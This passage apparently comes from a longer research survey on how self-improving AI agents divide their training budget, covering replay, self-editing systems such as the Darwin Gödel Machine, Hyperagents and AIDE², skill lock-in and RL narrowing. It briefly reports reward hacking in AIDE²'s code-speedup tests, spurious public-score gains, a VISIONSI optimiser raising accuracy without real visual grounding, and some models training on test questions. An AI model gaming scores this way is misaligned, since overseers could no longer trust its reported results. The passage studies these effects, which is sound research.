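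### Paying to keep old skills

In the replay method that Shen and colleagues tested, the model stores its correct answers and keeps practising them alongside new problems. It favours problems with a low success rate $p$, but avoids repeating the same ones by giving each the weight

$$(1-p)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\text{steps since last replay}}{\text{steps in one pass through the data}}\right).$$

A problem with a 20% success rate that the model replayed half a pass ago has a weight of 0.4. One with a 50% success rate that it hasn't replayed for a full pass has a weight of 0.5, so the model is more likely to replay it next. The success rates come from the latest ordinary attempts, which avoids separate testing but means they can be out of date.

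Replay reduced unrecovered loss in seven of eight comparisons and raised final accuracy in seven. Accuracy rose most on number puzzles, from 31.8% to 58.6%. Without replay, the model stopped finding correct answers to puzzles it had once solved, so it had no successes left to reinforce. All runs had the same number of training steps, but each step with replay processed extra examples.

Verma (2025), in *EDGE*, proposes a review schedule for human students that ranks topics by the gain per unit of time plus a term for the urgency of review. The schedule has not been tested, and its urgency term is flawed because it measures how fast memory is fading. Under the exponential forgetting curve that Verma assumes, memory fades fastest just after a review. If retention falls by about 5% a day, a student is losing 4.8 percentage points a day one day after a review, but only 3.0 a day after ten days,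 when 39 points are already gone. The amount already lost would be a better measure of urgency.

In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) use how much a model has forgotten to decide how much of the training budget goes to maintenance. They trained general language models further on legal or German text. Their method scores each new text by how much higher the model's loss is than a specialist model's, and each old text by how much the model's loss has risen since before the new training. It then trains on the highest-scoring texts from both groups. For example, if the model's loss on a legal text is 2.1 and the specialist's is 1.8, the text scores 0.3. An old text whose loss has risen from 2.0 to 2.4 scores 0.4, so it is chosen first. This is a version of the equal-marginal-gains rule in which maintenance competes with new learning for each place in the batch.

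At the start of training, the model had not yet forgotten anything, so the method used only new text. By the end, old text made up 19% to 32% of each batch. When trained on legal text, a 12-billion-parameter model forgot 43% less, measured by its loss on general text, than it did with old text fixed at 10%, and it learned the legal text equally well.

The method helps partly by removing the need to find the right fixed share by trial and error. When Thede and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on batches chosen by a much smaller one, the results were about the same as with a fixed share of 32%. However, the method requires training the specialist first and scoring twice as many texts as are used for training, although a smaller specialist worked about as well in their test.

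An agent can replay too many examples of old tasks as well as too few. In robot training, *ACCRUE* (2026) found that 10 to 20 stored episodes per task were too few to preserve old behaviour, but that increasing the number from 100 to 200 made performance worse. An agent may not need stored examples at all. In a small test in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a tiny model learned four number tasks in turn and forgot none of them when it practised on examples it had generated itself.

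Maintenance takes more of the budget as the number of skills grows. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a model in five stages and divided seven replay steps per stage among all the earlier subjects. In total, logic got 16 replay steps, mathematics 7, code 4 and safety 1. Giving each subject a fixed share instead raised the final average by 1.28 points, but an agent can't do this for an unlimited number of skills. If each skill needs 2% of the budget, twenty skills take 40% of it and fifty take all of it.

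The agent could instead let skills decay and repair them later. In the same experiments, a single recovery stage at the end scored within 0.3 points of the fixed-share method. That may suit an agent that trains for a week before anyone uses it. An agent already at work would serve its users badly in the meantime, and its allocator would need a reliable test of each neglected skill to time the repairs.

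## Spending effort on the ability to improve

The agent can also spend part of its week on its ability to improve instead of practicing its three skills. It can build a faster test suite, fix its training code or rewrite the procedure it uses to edit itself. This work makes later practice more efficient but doesn't directly raise any score, so a greedy allocator will skip it, just as it skips prerequisites.

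### When the investment pays

Suppose the agent has $B$ days and spends the first $m$ of them on its tools and methods, which multiplies its later learning speed by $g(m)$. The remaining days are then worth

$$g(m)\,(B-m)$$

days of practice at the original speed. Since extra practice never lowers competence in this model, the best $m$ is the one that maximises this product, whatever the shape of the learning curve. Setting the derivative to zero gives

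$$\frac{g'(m)}{g(m)} = \frac{1}{B-m}.$$

The agent should stop investing when the proportional increase in speed from a little more investment equals the share of the remaining time that the investment would use up.

If $g(m) = \sqrt{1+m}$, three days of investment double the agent's speed and eight days triple it. The best investment is then $(B-2)/3$ days, or nothing if the budget is two days or less. The table applies this to one skill with the learning curve $1-e^{-0.1x}$.

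| Budget | Best investment | Practice, in days at original speed | Final competence | Competence without investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | none | 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 5 days | 1 day | 5.7 | 43% | 39% |
| 11 days | 3 days | 16 | 80% | 67% |
| 26 days | 8 days | 54 | over 99% | 93% |

A longer budget justifies investing a larger share of it in the ability to improve. But the investment adds most to competence at 11 days, because after 26 days the agent has almost nothing left to learn in this skill. An agent with many skills to improve could put the extra practice into the others.

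An agent should start by improving its ability to learn, because this speeds up only the practice that follows, and near the end too little practice remains to make up for the time spent. Suppose a tool takes one day to build and makes learning 25% faster. With seven days left, building it leaves six days of practice, equivalent to 7.5 days without the tool. With three days left, it leaves two days of practice, equivalent to 2.5. The agent breaks even with five days left. It also has to guess the speedup in advance, and a little practice before building the tool may show it what is slowing it down.

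Improvement *compounds* if better tools also speed up the next improvement. Suppose the first round of investment takes a day, and each round speeds up all later work, including later rounds, by 25%. Three rounds then take 2.44 days instead of 3. But if each improvement takes 25% more work to find than the one before, the effects cancel and every round takes a full day. A rising score is therefore weak evidence of compounding, because an improver that never gets better at improving can also raise the score.

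### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected score. A language-model agent cannot produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. Its system starts with one coding agent, which has a fixed language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats the following cycle 80 times.

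1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents. An agent's chance is roughly proportional to its test score and inversely proportional to its number of working children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

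Under the rule in step 1, an agent that scores 40% and has four working children is a third as likely to become a parent as one that scores 30% and has one working child. Weaker agents stay available because one of them may be a better starting point.

The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs and a step for reviewing their own solutions.

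Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every edit, and a version without the archive, in which each new agent replaced the last. Both did worse than the full system. The first comparison suggests that agents that had become better at coding were also better at editing themselves, an assumption the design relies on.

### Choosing an agent by its descendants

An agent that scores well is not necessarily a good one to improve further. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, compared the scores used to select agents with the best result each agent's descendants later reached. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, SICA, so the scores accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in descendants' best results.

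Their alternative is to judge an agent by its *clade*, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The agent's score is the number of tests the whole clade has passed divided by the number it has taken. Here are two invented agents.

| | Own tests passed | Descendants' tests passed | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 of 60 | 40 of 120 | 39% |
| Agent B | 24 of 60 | 70 of 120 | 52% |

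Agent A's own score is higher, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to build on Agent B. It chooses which agent to build on by Thompson sampling over the clade scores, and explores less as the budget runs out.

Clade scores correlated with later success at 0.78 and 0.63 on the two benchmarks when each agent was weighted by the number of test results behind its estimate. With equal weights, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.87, and 0.51 is not much higher than SICA's 0.44 on the same benchmark. A new agent has no descendants, so the system has to spend effort creating and testing some before the clade score adds any information.

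The system also has to divide its budget between making new agents and testing old ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine immediately tests each new agent on a batch of tasks, so an agent that fails nine in a row can still get a tenth. The Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one test at a time, favouring agents with good records. After $N$ tests, it creates a new agent if it has at most $N^{0.6}$ agents, which is about 16 after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

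Wang and colleagues gave each system the same starting agent, which solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and allowed up to 800 tests. The best agents from SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 50.0%, 53.3% and 56.7% of the tasks, respectively. SICA had stalled after 360 tests because of repeated errors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved only two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it used less than half the computing time (517 processor-hours against 1,231). Some of that reduction came from running edits and tests in parallel.

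A larger run produced an agent that also outperformed its ancestor on 207 tasks it had never seen, scoring 40.1% compared with 34.8%. A human-designed agent using the same language model scored 39.6%.

In later work, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each edit on comparisons across tasks and family lines, rather than on one agent's failure at one task. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports a score of 78.3% on the same 60 tasks, but with a different language model, so the score doesn't show how much the method contributed.

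### An improver that can edit itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns test logs into an instruction for the next edit. They wrote it for coding, and the agent can't change it. The system also assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks gets better at editing its own program. That assumption fails outside coding, since getting better at writing poetry doesn't by itself make an agent better at editing its program.

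In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine two agents in one editable program. The task agent performs the assigned tasks, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. In the main experiments, people still set the tests and the rule for choosing which earlier versions to build on.

On Polyglot, this system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly in line with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers also tried two tasks far from ordinary coding: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on test tasks over five runs.

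| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent frozen | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 59% | 0.348 |

The 71-point gain in paper review exaggerates the agent's improvement. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, while a coin toss would get half the decisions right, so much of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer. The lead over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant in either domain.

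A transfer test gives stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents from the runs on papers and robots, froze them, and gave each 50 attempts to build an agent that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The median gain was 63 points. Meta agents from the original starting point and from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gain. Moving only the meta agent to the new domain produced a gain of 62 points, compared with 10 for moving only the task agent, so the skill that carried over was skill at improving an agent.

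Part of that skill was bookkeeping. Without being told to, the meta agents had written themselves a memory for findings and plans, and a tracker that applies the two-window estimate of learning progress to groups of five agents.

The head start mostly disappeared over a longer run. With 200 attempts and a meta agent free to keep changing, the transferred agents reached 64% and agents starting from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A faster learner loses its lead this way when the learning curve flattens. The 50-attempt test also didn't count the attempts used to produce the transferred meta agents, which came from runs of 100 attempts each. If all of those attempts count toward the grading task, the transferred agents needed 150 attempts to gain 63 points, so producing them may not have been worthwhile for one new task. It probably would be worthwhile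 if they were reused on several new tasks.

### AIDE² and spurious gains

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco. An inner agent works on engineering problems, such as training a model or improving another agent's scaffold. It has a fixed dollar budget for each problem, which must cover both its language-model use and running its code. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's program.

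The inner agent can see a public score as it works, but the outer loop keeps a rewrite only if it gets the best grade so far on private data that the inner agent never sees. In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749.

The gains carried over to four outside benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
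|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning contests | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Research code | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly outperforms the human-built one in the programming contests. Its lead in machine-learning contests and research code is small enough to be due to chance, and the weather result comes from one task with three runs per agent.

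Some of the changes affected how the agent allocates effort. The final agent uses an upper confidence bound to divide its effort among five ways of drafting a solution, with a softmax choice on 30% of steps. It also sends the language model shorter prompts, up to about 50 times shorter by the end of a run, which leaves money for more attempts.

Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade beat the current agent on the public score. An agent that judged itself by the score it could see would have accepted these spurious gains and built on them.

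Grading agents on private data doesn't stop some from scoring well by luck. If the grades had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the luckiest of 99 equally good agents would score about 0.025 above its true level. The measured gain was 0.075 and largely held up elsewhere, so luck can't explain all of it. But wrongly accepting one edit affects every later edit. The final agent also includes at least one useless addition, a rule against lucky high scores that never changed which solution it chose.

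Srikanth and colleagues checked for reward hacking on a separate set of 38 tests, in which agents sped up small pieces of code. They counted a case as reward hacking if the faster code crashed inside a real training program or lost more than half of its speed-up there. The rate fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for a lower rate. The human-built agent's rate was 39%.

To test whether improvements compounded, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an *ignition test*. They put a self-improved agent from halfway through the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Each agent made three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The self-improved agent's final grade averaged 0.780, and the human-built agent's averaged 0.782. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but they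 consider three runs per agent too few to conclude that it was faster.

### Good execution, little change of strategy

These systems all run inside a human-written loop that repeatedly prompts for new versions. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to manage their own experiments. Each agent had ten hours and one processor to train a small language model for a given test.

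Lim and colleagues distinguish strategy, meaning the training algorithm, the source of data and the sequence of stages, from execution, which covers everything else, such as settings, data formats and bug fixes. If $V$ is the agent's best score, $V^*(s)$ is the best score possible with its strategy $s$, and $V^*$ is the best score with any strategy, then

$$V^* - V = \big(V^* - V^*(s)\big) + \big(V^*(s) - V\big).$$

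Suppose the agent has reached 70%, its current strategy could reach 75%, and the best strategy could reach 90%. Tuning the current strategy can add at most 5 points, and the other 15 require a new strategy.

Lim and colleagues examined records of 1,338 attempts. The agents executed competently and raised the model's score on every benchmark, but they changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 transitions between training runs, or 2.1%. The initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually trained all of the model's weights, while OpenAI's Codex CLI usually chose a method that trains only a small number of them. Even on a mathematics competition where final scores were close to zero, no agent changed strategy in more than about 11% of transitions.

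In one experiment, experience improved an agent's execution but not its strategy. The agent had a journal, a library of training recipes and a second agent to review its results. The first agent's average score on three tests rose from 33% to 49%. It followed all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On a programming test, it wrote a script for reinforcement learning but never ran it.

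Lim and colleagues then copied one run on each test partway through and told the copy which strategy to switch to. With the same remaining budget, the copies beat the original runs on all three tests, by up to 17.44 points, so the agents could carry out a better plan than the one they had chosen. When the researchers asked an agent to reconsider without naming an alternative, it kept its strategy every time.

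The researchers picked the moment and the new strategy, so this shows that a good switch was available, not that switching usually helps. The agent also ran on Opus 4.6, an older Claude model. Lim and colleagues left out several newer ones because their results varied too much or they trained on test questions.

As a partial remedy, AIDE²'s final agent develops its best solution so far with a different drafting strategy every five steps, whether or not its current strategy seems to be working. A self-directed agent could likewise reserve a fixed share of its budget for trying a strategy other than its current one.

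### Whether improvement compounds

Reviews of the field are cautious. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them, but that nobody has shown that improvement reliably accelerates. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in a survey of 1,250 papers with the same main title, warn that terms such as "self-evolve" cover very different ambitions. Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026), in *who evaluates the evaluator*, report that these systems tend to improve for a while and then level off. Where they level off depends on the system and on how well it measures improvement.

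The experiments fit this assessment. The transfer test in *Hyperagents* is good evidence that an agent can become a better improver. But it covers only one step, from an untrained improver to a trained one, and compounding would require the trained improver to produce a still better one with fewer resources. The ignition test comes closest to checking this, and it showed no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. Company figures on automated research don't resolve the question either, since they mostly measure how much work agents do.

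An equal-budget comparison could test whether improving the improver is worth the effort. Researchers would start two runs from the same task agent and give both the same total budget. One run would use the original improver throughout. The other would use the improved one, with the effort spent producing it deducted from its budget. If the second run finished ahead on tests that neither had seen, improving the improver was worthwhile. To find out whether the gains compound, researchers would repeat the comparison with each new generation of improver. If every generation reduced the effort needed for a given gain by another 20%, improvement would be compounding. If the savings fell from 20% to 5% to nothing, the early work on the improver would have been worthwhile, but more of it would not help.

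Such a control takes many runs because results vary from run to run. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation four times out of five requires about 63 runs on each side. At AIDE²'s pace of roughly four days for 50 steps, that is about 500 days of running time, though many runs could go in parallel. Until someone runs one, an agent planning its week should count on a one-off increase in speed, do the work for it early, and not assume that the next increase will take less effort.

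## How agents become locked into narrow skills

*Lock-in* occurs when past allocation keeps an agent on the same few skills even though broader effort would serve its objective better. An agent that spends 70% of its budget on coding may be locked in, doing so mainly because it practised coding last month. It may instead have chosen to specialise because its users mostly want code, or because practising coding still brings more benefit than practising anything else. The budget shares alone don't show which has happened.

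### A test for lock-in

An agent has specialised by choice if it would divide its budget the same way when starting again with its original skills, a full budget and everything it now knows about its learning curves. Otherwise, its history explains at least part of its concentration on a few skills.

Suppose that in the invented week, the agent spent three days on coding, three on mathematics and one on web research, and then learned how quickly web research improves after a slow start. If all skills count equally, it would redo the week with two of the coding days moved to web research. If 80% of requests concern coding, it would keep all three coding days and take the two days from mathematics instead. Whether the three days of coding pass the test therefore depends on the agent's objective.

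An agent that fails the test should compare its plans again, given its current skills and remaining budget, but it should not always switch. Practice has already changed its skills, so an agent that discovers halfway through its budget that it chose the worse of two skills may still do better by staying with it. The agent is locked in if a broader plan would be better from this point and it keeps its current plan anyway.

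An agent can also pass the test because it has too little evidence about the skills it has neglected. If it gave up on web research after one day, it believes that a day of web research adds about 2 points, so it would make the same choice again.

### Early success attracts practice

The organisation theorist James March described this feedback loop in 1991, in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. A company can refine what it already does, which March called exploitation, or try something new, which he called exploration. Refinement produces good results sooner and more reliably, so a company that learns from its results does more of it and gets better at it, which makes the alternatives look even worse. In March's simulation, organisations whose members were slow to adopt the shared beliefs ended up knowing more than those whose members adopted them quickly, because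 the slow learners preserved a variety of beliefs that the organisation could learn from.

Luck alone can start the loop. Suppose an agent has one recorded success in coding and one in another equally useful skill. It chooses which to practise with probability proportional to recorded successes, and each session adds one success to the practised skill. If the first session goes to coding, coding has two of the three successes and a two-thirds chance of getting the next session. This process is called Pólya's urn. Coding's share of practice eventually settles, but before the first session it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%, so there is a 20% chance that one of the skills ends up with more than 90%. If the agent instead chooses in proportion to the square of the successes, it eventually practises only one skill.

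Patil and colleagues warn that rewarding current merit deprives late bloomers of resources, and they cite Singapore's education system as a real example. An agent that allocates effort by learning progress moves on from skills it has mastered, but it can still abandon a skill that improves slowly at first.

### Automatic graders make some progress visible

An agent can run a thousand software tests in minutes, but it may need a person to judge a literature review. Each measurement of a 5-point gain requires 800 graded tasks, which would take that person 133 hours at ten minutes a review. An agent that allocates practice by measured progress would record gains in coding and none in literature reviews, whatever the true gains were. It would then practise coding more, widening the kind of gap that already exists between the research tasks OpenAI's agents handle well and those they handle badly.

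Grading also favours small, separate skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) notes that rewards and checkers may be easier to design for smaller tasks. But an agent can master each part of a job and still be unable to do the whole job. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, models that practised two skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed to carry this over to problems that needed both.

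Even within one task, an agent may improve only the part that earns a score. *VISIONSI* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer questions about images and mark the region that supports each answer. An optimiser called GEPA rewrote the agents' instructions and kept the revisions that raised answer accuracy, but it gave no credit for marking the right region.

Across three models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points. When the researchers blurred the images, 3.8 of those points remained, so about half of the gain did not depend on seeing the image clearly. For the smallest model, almost all of the gain remained even under the strongest blur. Some agents also got worse at marking the right region while their answers improved. When Jin and colleagues added credit for reliable visual evidence, average accuracy rose a further 8.3 points, and the overlap between marked and correct regions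 rose 10.8 points. The better grader improved both measures, but building it required someone to notice what the old one left out.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

Researchers have argued about this since 2025. Most of the evidence uses *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

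$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Training can raise pass@$k$ for small $k$ and lower it for large $k$. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, and its pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises the success rate to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 30%, but pass@256 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

#### The evidence for narrowing

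*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter original model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

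Obvious adjustments did not solve the problem. Making 32 attempts per training question instead of 8 helped slightly, and sampling more varied answers from the trained model did not close the gap. A penalty for straying from the original model made pass@128 much worse. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, improved pass@k at every value of k.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a smaller comparison in which the original model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. Based on this result, the team cancelled a longer training run, reasoning that more of the same training would not uncover new abilities. A difference of one problem is no evidence that the model could solve fewer problems after training, but it does suggest that this training had not expanded what it could solve. The paper limits the conclusion to the team's own setup.

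A theoretical account of the narrowing comes from Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*. Let $\pi(v)$ be the probability that the model makes choice $v$, and $A(v)$ the advantage of that choice. Rearranged slightly, their formula for the expected change in the model's internal score for $v$ is

$$\eta\,\pi(v)\Big[A(v)-\sum_u \pi(u)A(u)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The bracket measures how much better the choice is than the model's average, but the factor in front of it is how often the model already makes that choice. Suppose the model uses one method half the time, with a bracket of 0.2, and a better method once in a thousand attempts, with a bracket of 0.4. The common method gets 250 times the push.

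*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses concentrate on problems the original model rarely solves. Those successes are too rare to appear reliably in the small groups of attempts used for training.

The same formula suggests that the model's range of methods can expand later in training. Once the common method has nearly taken over, the model's average performance is close to that method's, so the method's bracket approaches zero. The better method still has a positive bracket, so it can now become more likely if the model occasionally uses it. Yao and colleagues conclude that early training tends to narrow a model and prolonged training can broaden it.

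#### The evidence for expansion

The clearest demonstrations use artificial tasks, where researchers know what the model had already learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model separate rules for transforming strings of characters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two rules. The model could then solve combinations it had never seen, including combinations of more than two rules. The ability also carried over to a different task whose basic skills the model already knew. Training the model to imitate the same data produced none of these results. But reinforcement learning on the separate rules alone did not teach the model to combine them.

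Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small network from scratch to simplify strings one step at a time. They then gave it problems whose ordinary solutions were too long for its output limit, so it needed shortcuts. Before reinforcement learning, the network solved 17.5% of 80 test problems within 1,024 attempts and none at the two hardest levels. Afterward, it could reliably solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. The researchers knew every valid step, so they could confirm that the network had learned legitimate shortcuts that combined several steps into one. These shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered ordinary steps.

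Larger models provide evidence as well. The search agent in *KARL* (2026) did better with two attempts than its original model did with sixteen. In *PRISM* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned to solve coding problems on which it had failed all sixteen initial attempts. But sixteen attempts are too few to establish what the original models couldn't solve. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 72% chance of failing sixteen times in a row, and many of the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found occurred at more than sixteen attempts.

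#### What counts as being able to solve a problem

Pass@k also gives credit for right answers reached by wrong reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that reinforcement learning then improves results at every $k$. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read some of the solutions. For 24 of 25 grade-school problems that the original model rarely solved, they found at least one sound solution. Lucky guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the model's correct answers to those problems, though they checked only a small part of their results.

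*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) criticizes pass@k for ignoring reliability. A problem with a 1% success rate has a 92% chance of counting as solved at 256 attempts. An agent with an automatic grader can use that rare success because the grader will pick it out, but an agent writing a report for someone usually can't. Further training would also build on rare successes, so an agent that loses them while becoming more reliable can be harder to improve later.

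#### How both results can be right

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers the most useful reconciliation. Qu tested three small language models on two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Qu varied what the models had learned before reinforcement learning and tested them on 150 problems that combined the operations. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

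| Training before reinforcement learning | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@64, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

In the second row, the model could perform each operation perfectly but never combined them successfully, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reward. After a hundred examples it had a few successes, and training then expanded what it could solve. In the last row, most problems were already within reach, and training mainly made the model more reliable. Another model, Gemma, did learn after practising the operations separately. It had never solved a test problem beforehand, but it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave reinforcement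 learning enough successes to reward.

*Select and Improve* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning extends a skill first learned from examples but doesn't create one from scratch, and notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. The difference may depend on whether the model ever produces a correct combination by chance.

A small amount of outside help can supply the missing successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models, while the paper's own method raised it by 9.8 points. In each of three rounds, the method located problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran reinforcement learning. Because the model also learned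 from a teacher, the gain doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that the limits of reinforcement learning depend on the starting model, the task and the length of training.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on familiar tasks mostly makes an agent's existing solutions more reliable, and it can lose some rare ones. It can also build new skills if the agent succeeds occasionally and practises for long enough. An agent deciding what to practise risks focusing so heavily on one method that it loses the rare successes that would have shown another method was worth learning.

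### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose its *plasticity*, the ability to learn new things, which is different from forgetting old skills. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses, then trained the same network on thousands of new pairs, one after another. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, and the tasks did not get harder on average. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse.

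In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although its surroundings never changed. By 20 million steps, it was failing every attempt. Many units in its neural network had become nearly inactive.

These small networks bore little resemblance to a modern chatbot. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) reports a more realistic test on eight language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. The researchers trained each model on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) per turn. After each full rotation, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, measured how fast it learned, and then discarded the copy.

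Every model eventually got slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first rotation, and the 83-million-parameter model only after the seventh. The fitted onset, in number of language turns, is

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens, which agrees roughly with earlier work, but that is already three times the size of the largest model tested.

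The loss of plasticity was small, and differences in how well each language prepares a model for Vietnamese often hid it. A week of practice is therefore unlikely to do noticeable harm by itself. But the models also lost plasticity when they studied all eight languages mixed together, so ordinary pretraining reduces it too, and an agent may begin its first week with some plasticity already lost. If new skills then improve slowly, an allocator that favors the skills improving fastest will send the agent back to its old ones.

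### Libraries and task generators that favour what they contain

A library of saved tools makes some tasks easier than others. Suppose an agent has 40 coding tools and 2 for web research, and builds new tools by combining pairs of old ones. Of the 861 possible pairs, 780 use only coding tools and one uses only research tools. An agent that chose pairs at random would keep building mostly coding tools.

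Saved instructions can also preserve a bad habit. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, GEPA's rewritten instructions gave "metal" as a sample answer to questions about materials. The agent correctly answered "metal" when asked about a bus, but it marked a bicycle beside the bus as the evidence and kept giving the same answer when the image was blurred. Because the answer was right, the score did not show that the line should be deleted.

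Task generators have a similar weakness. The puzzle writer in the Countdown project, for example, settled on a single difficulty. But reuse is not always harmful. By the end of training, most of the shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues' network used were ones it had found earlier, yet it was still discovering new ones and solving harder problems. None of these experiments directly measures how a library changes an agent's budget, so the evidence for this loop is weaker than for the others.

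### Counting effective skills

Concentration is easy to track. If skill $i$ receives a share $s_i$ of the budget, the *effective number of skills* is the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\left(-\sum_i s_i\ln s_i\right).$$

Splitting effort equally among four skills gives 4 effective skills, and putting all effort into one gives 1. Shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% have an entropy of 0.94, which gives about 2.6 effective skills. Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity in a habitat.

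The effective number depends on how the list divides skills. If the agent splits coding into Python and JavaScript, with 35% each, its effective number rises from 2.6 to 4.2 even though its practice hasn't changed. The formula also treats algebra and geometry as no more alike than algebra and cooking. An agent that works on one skill a day has an effective number of 1 each day and perhaps 4 over the month, so comparisons should use periods of the same length.

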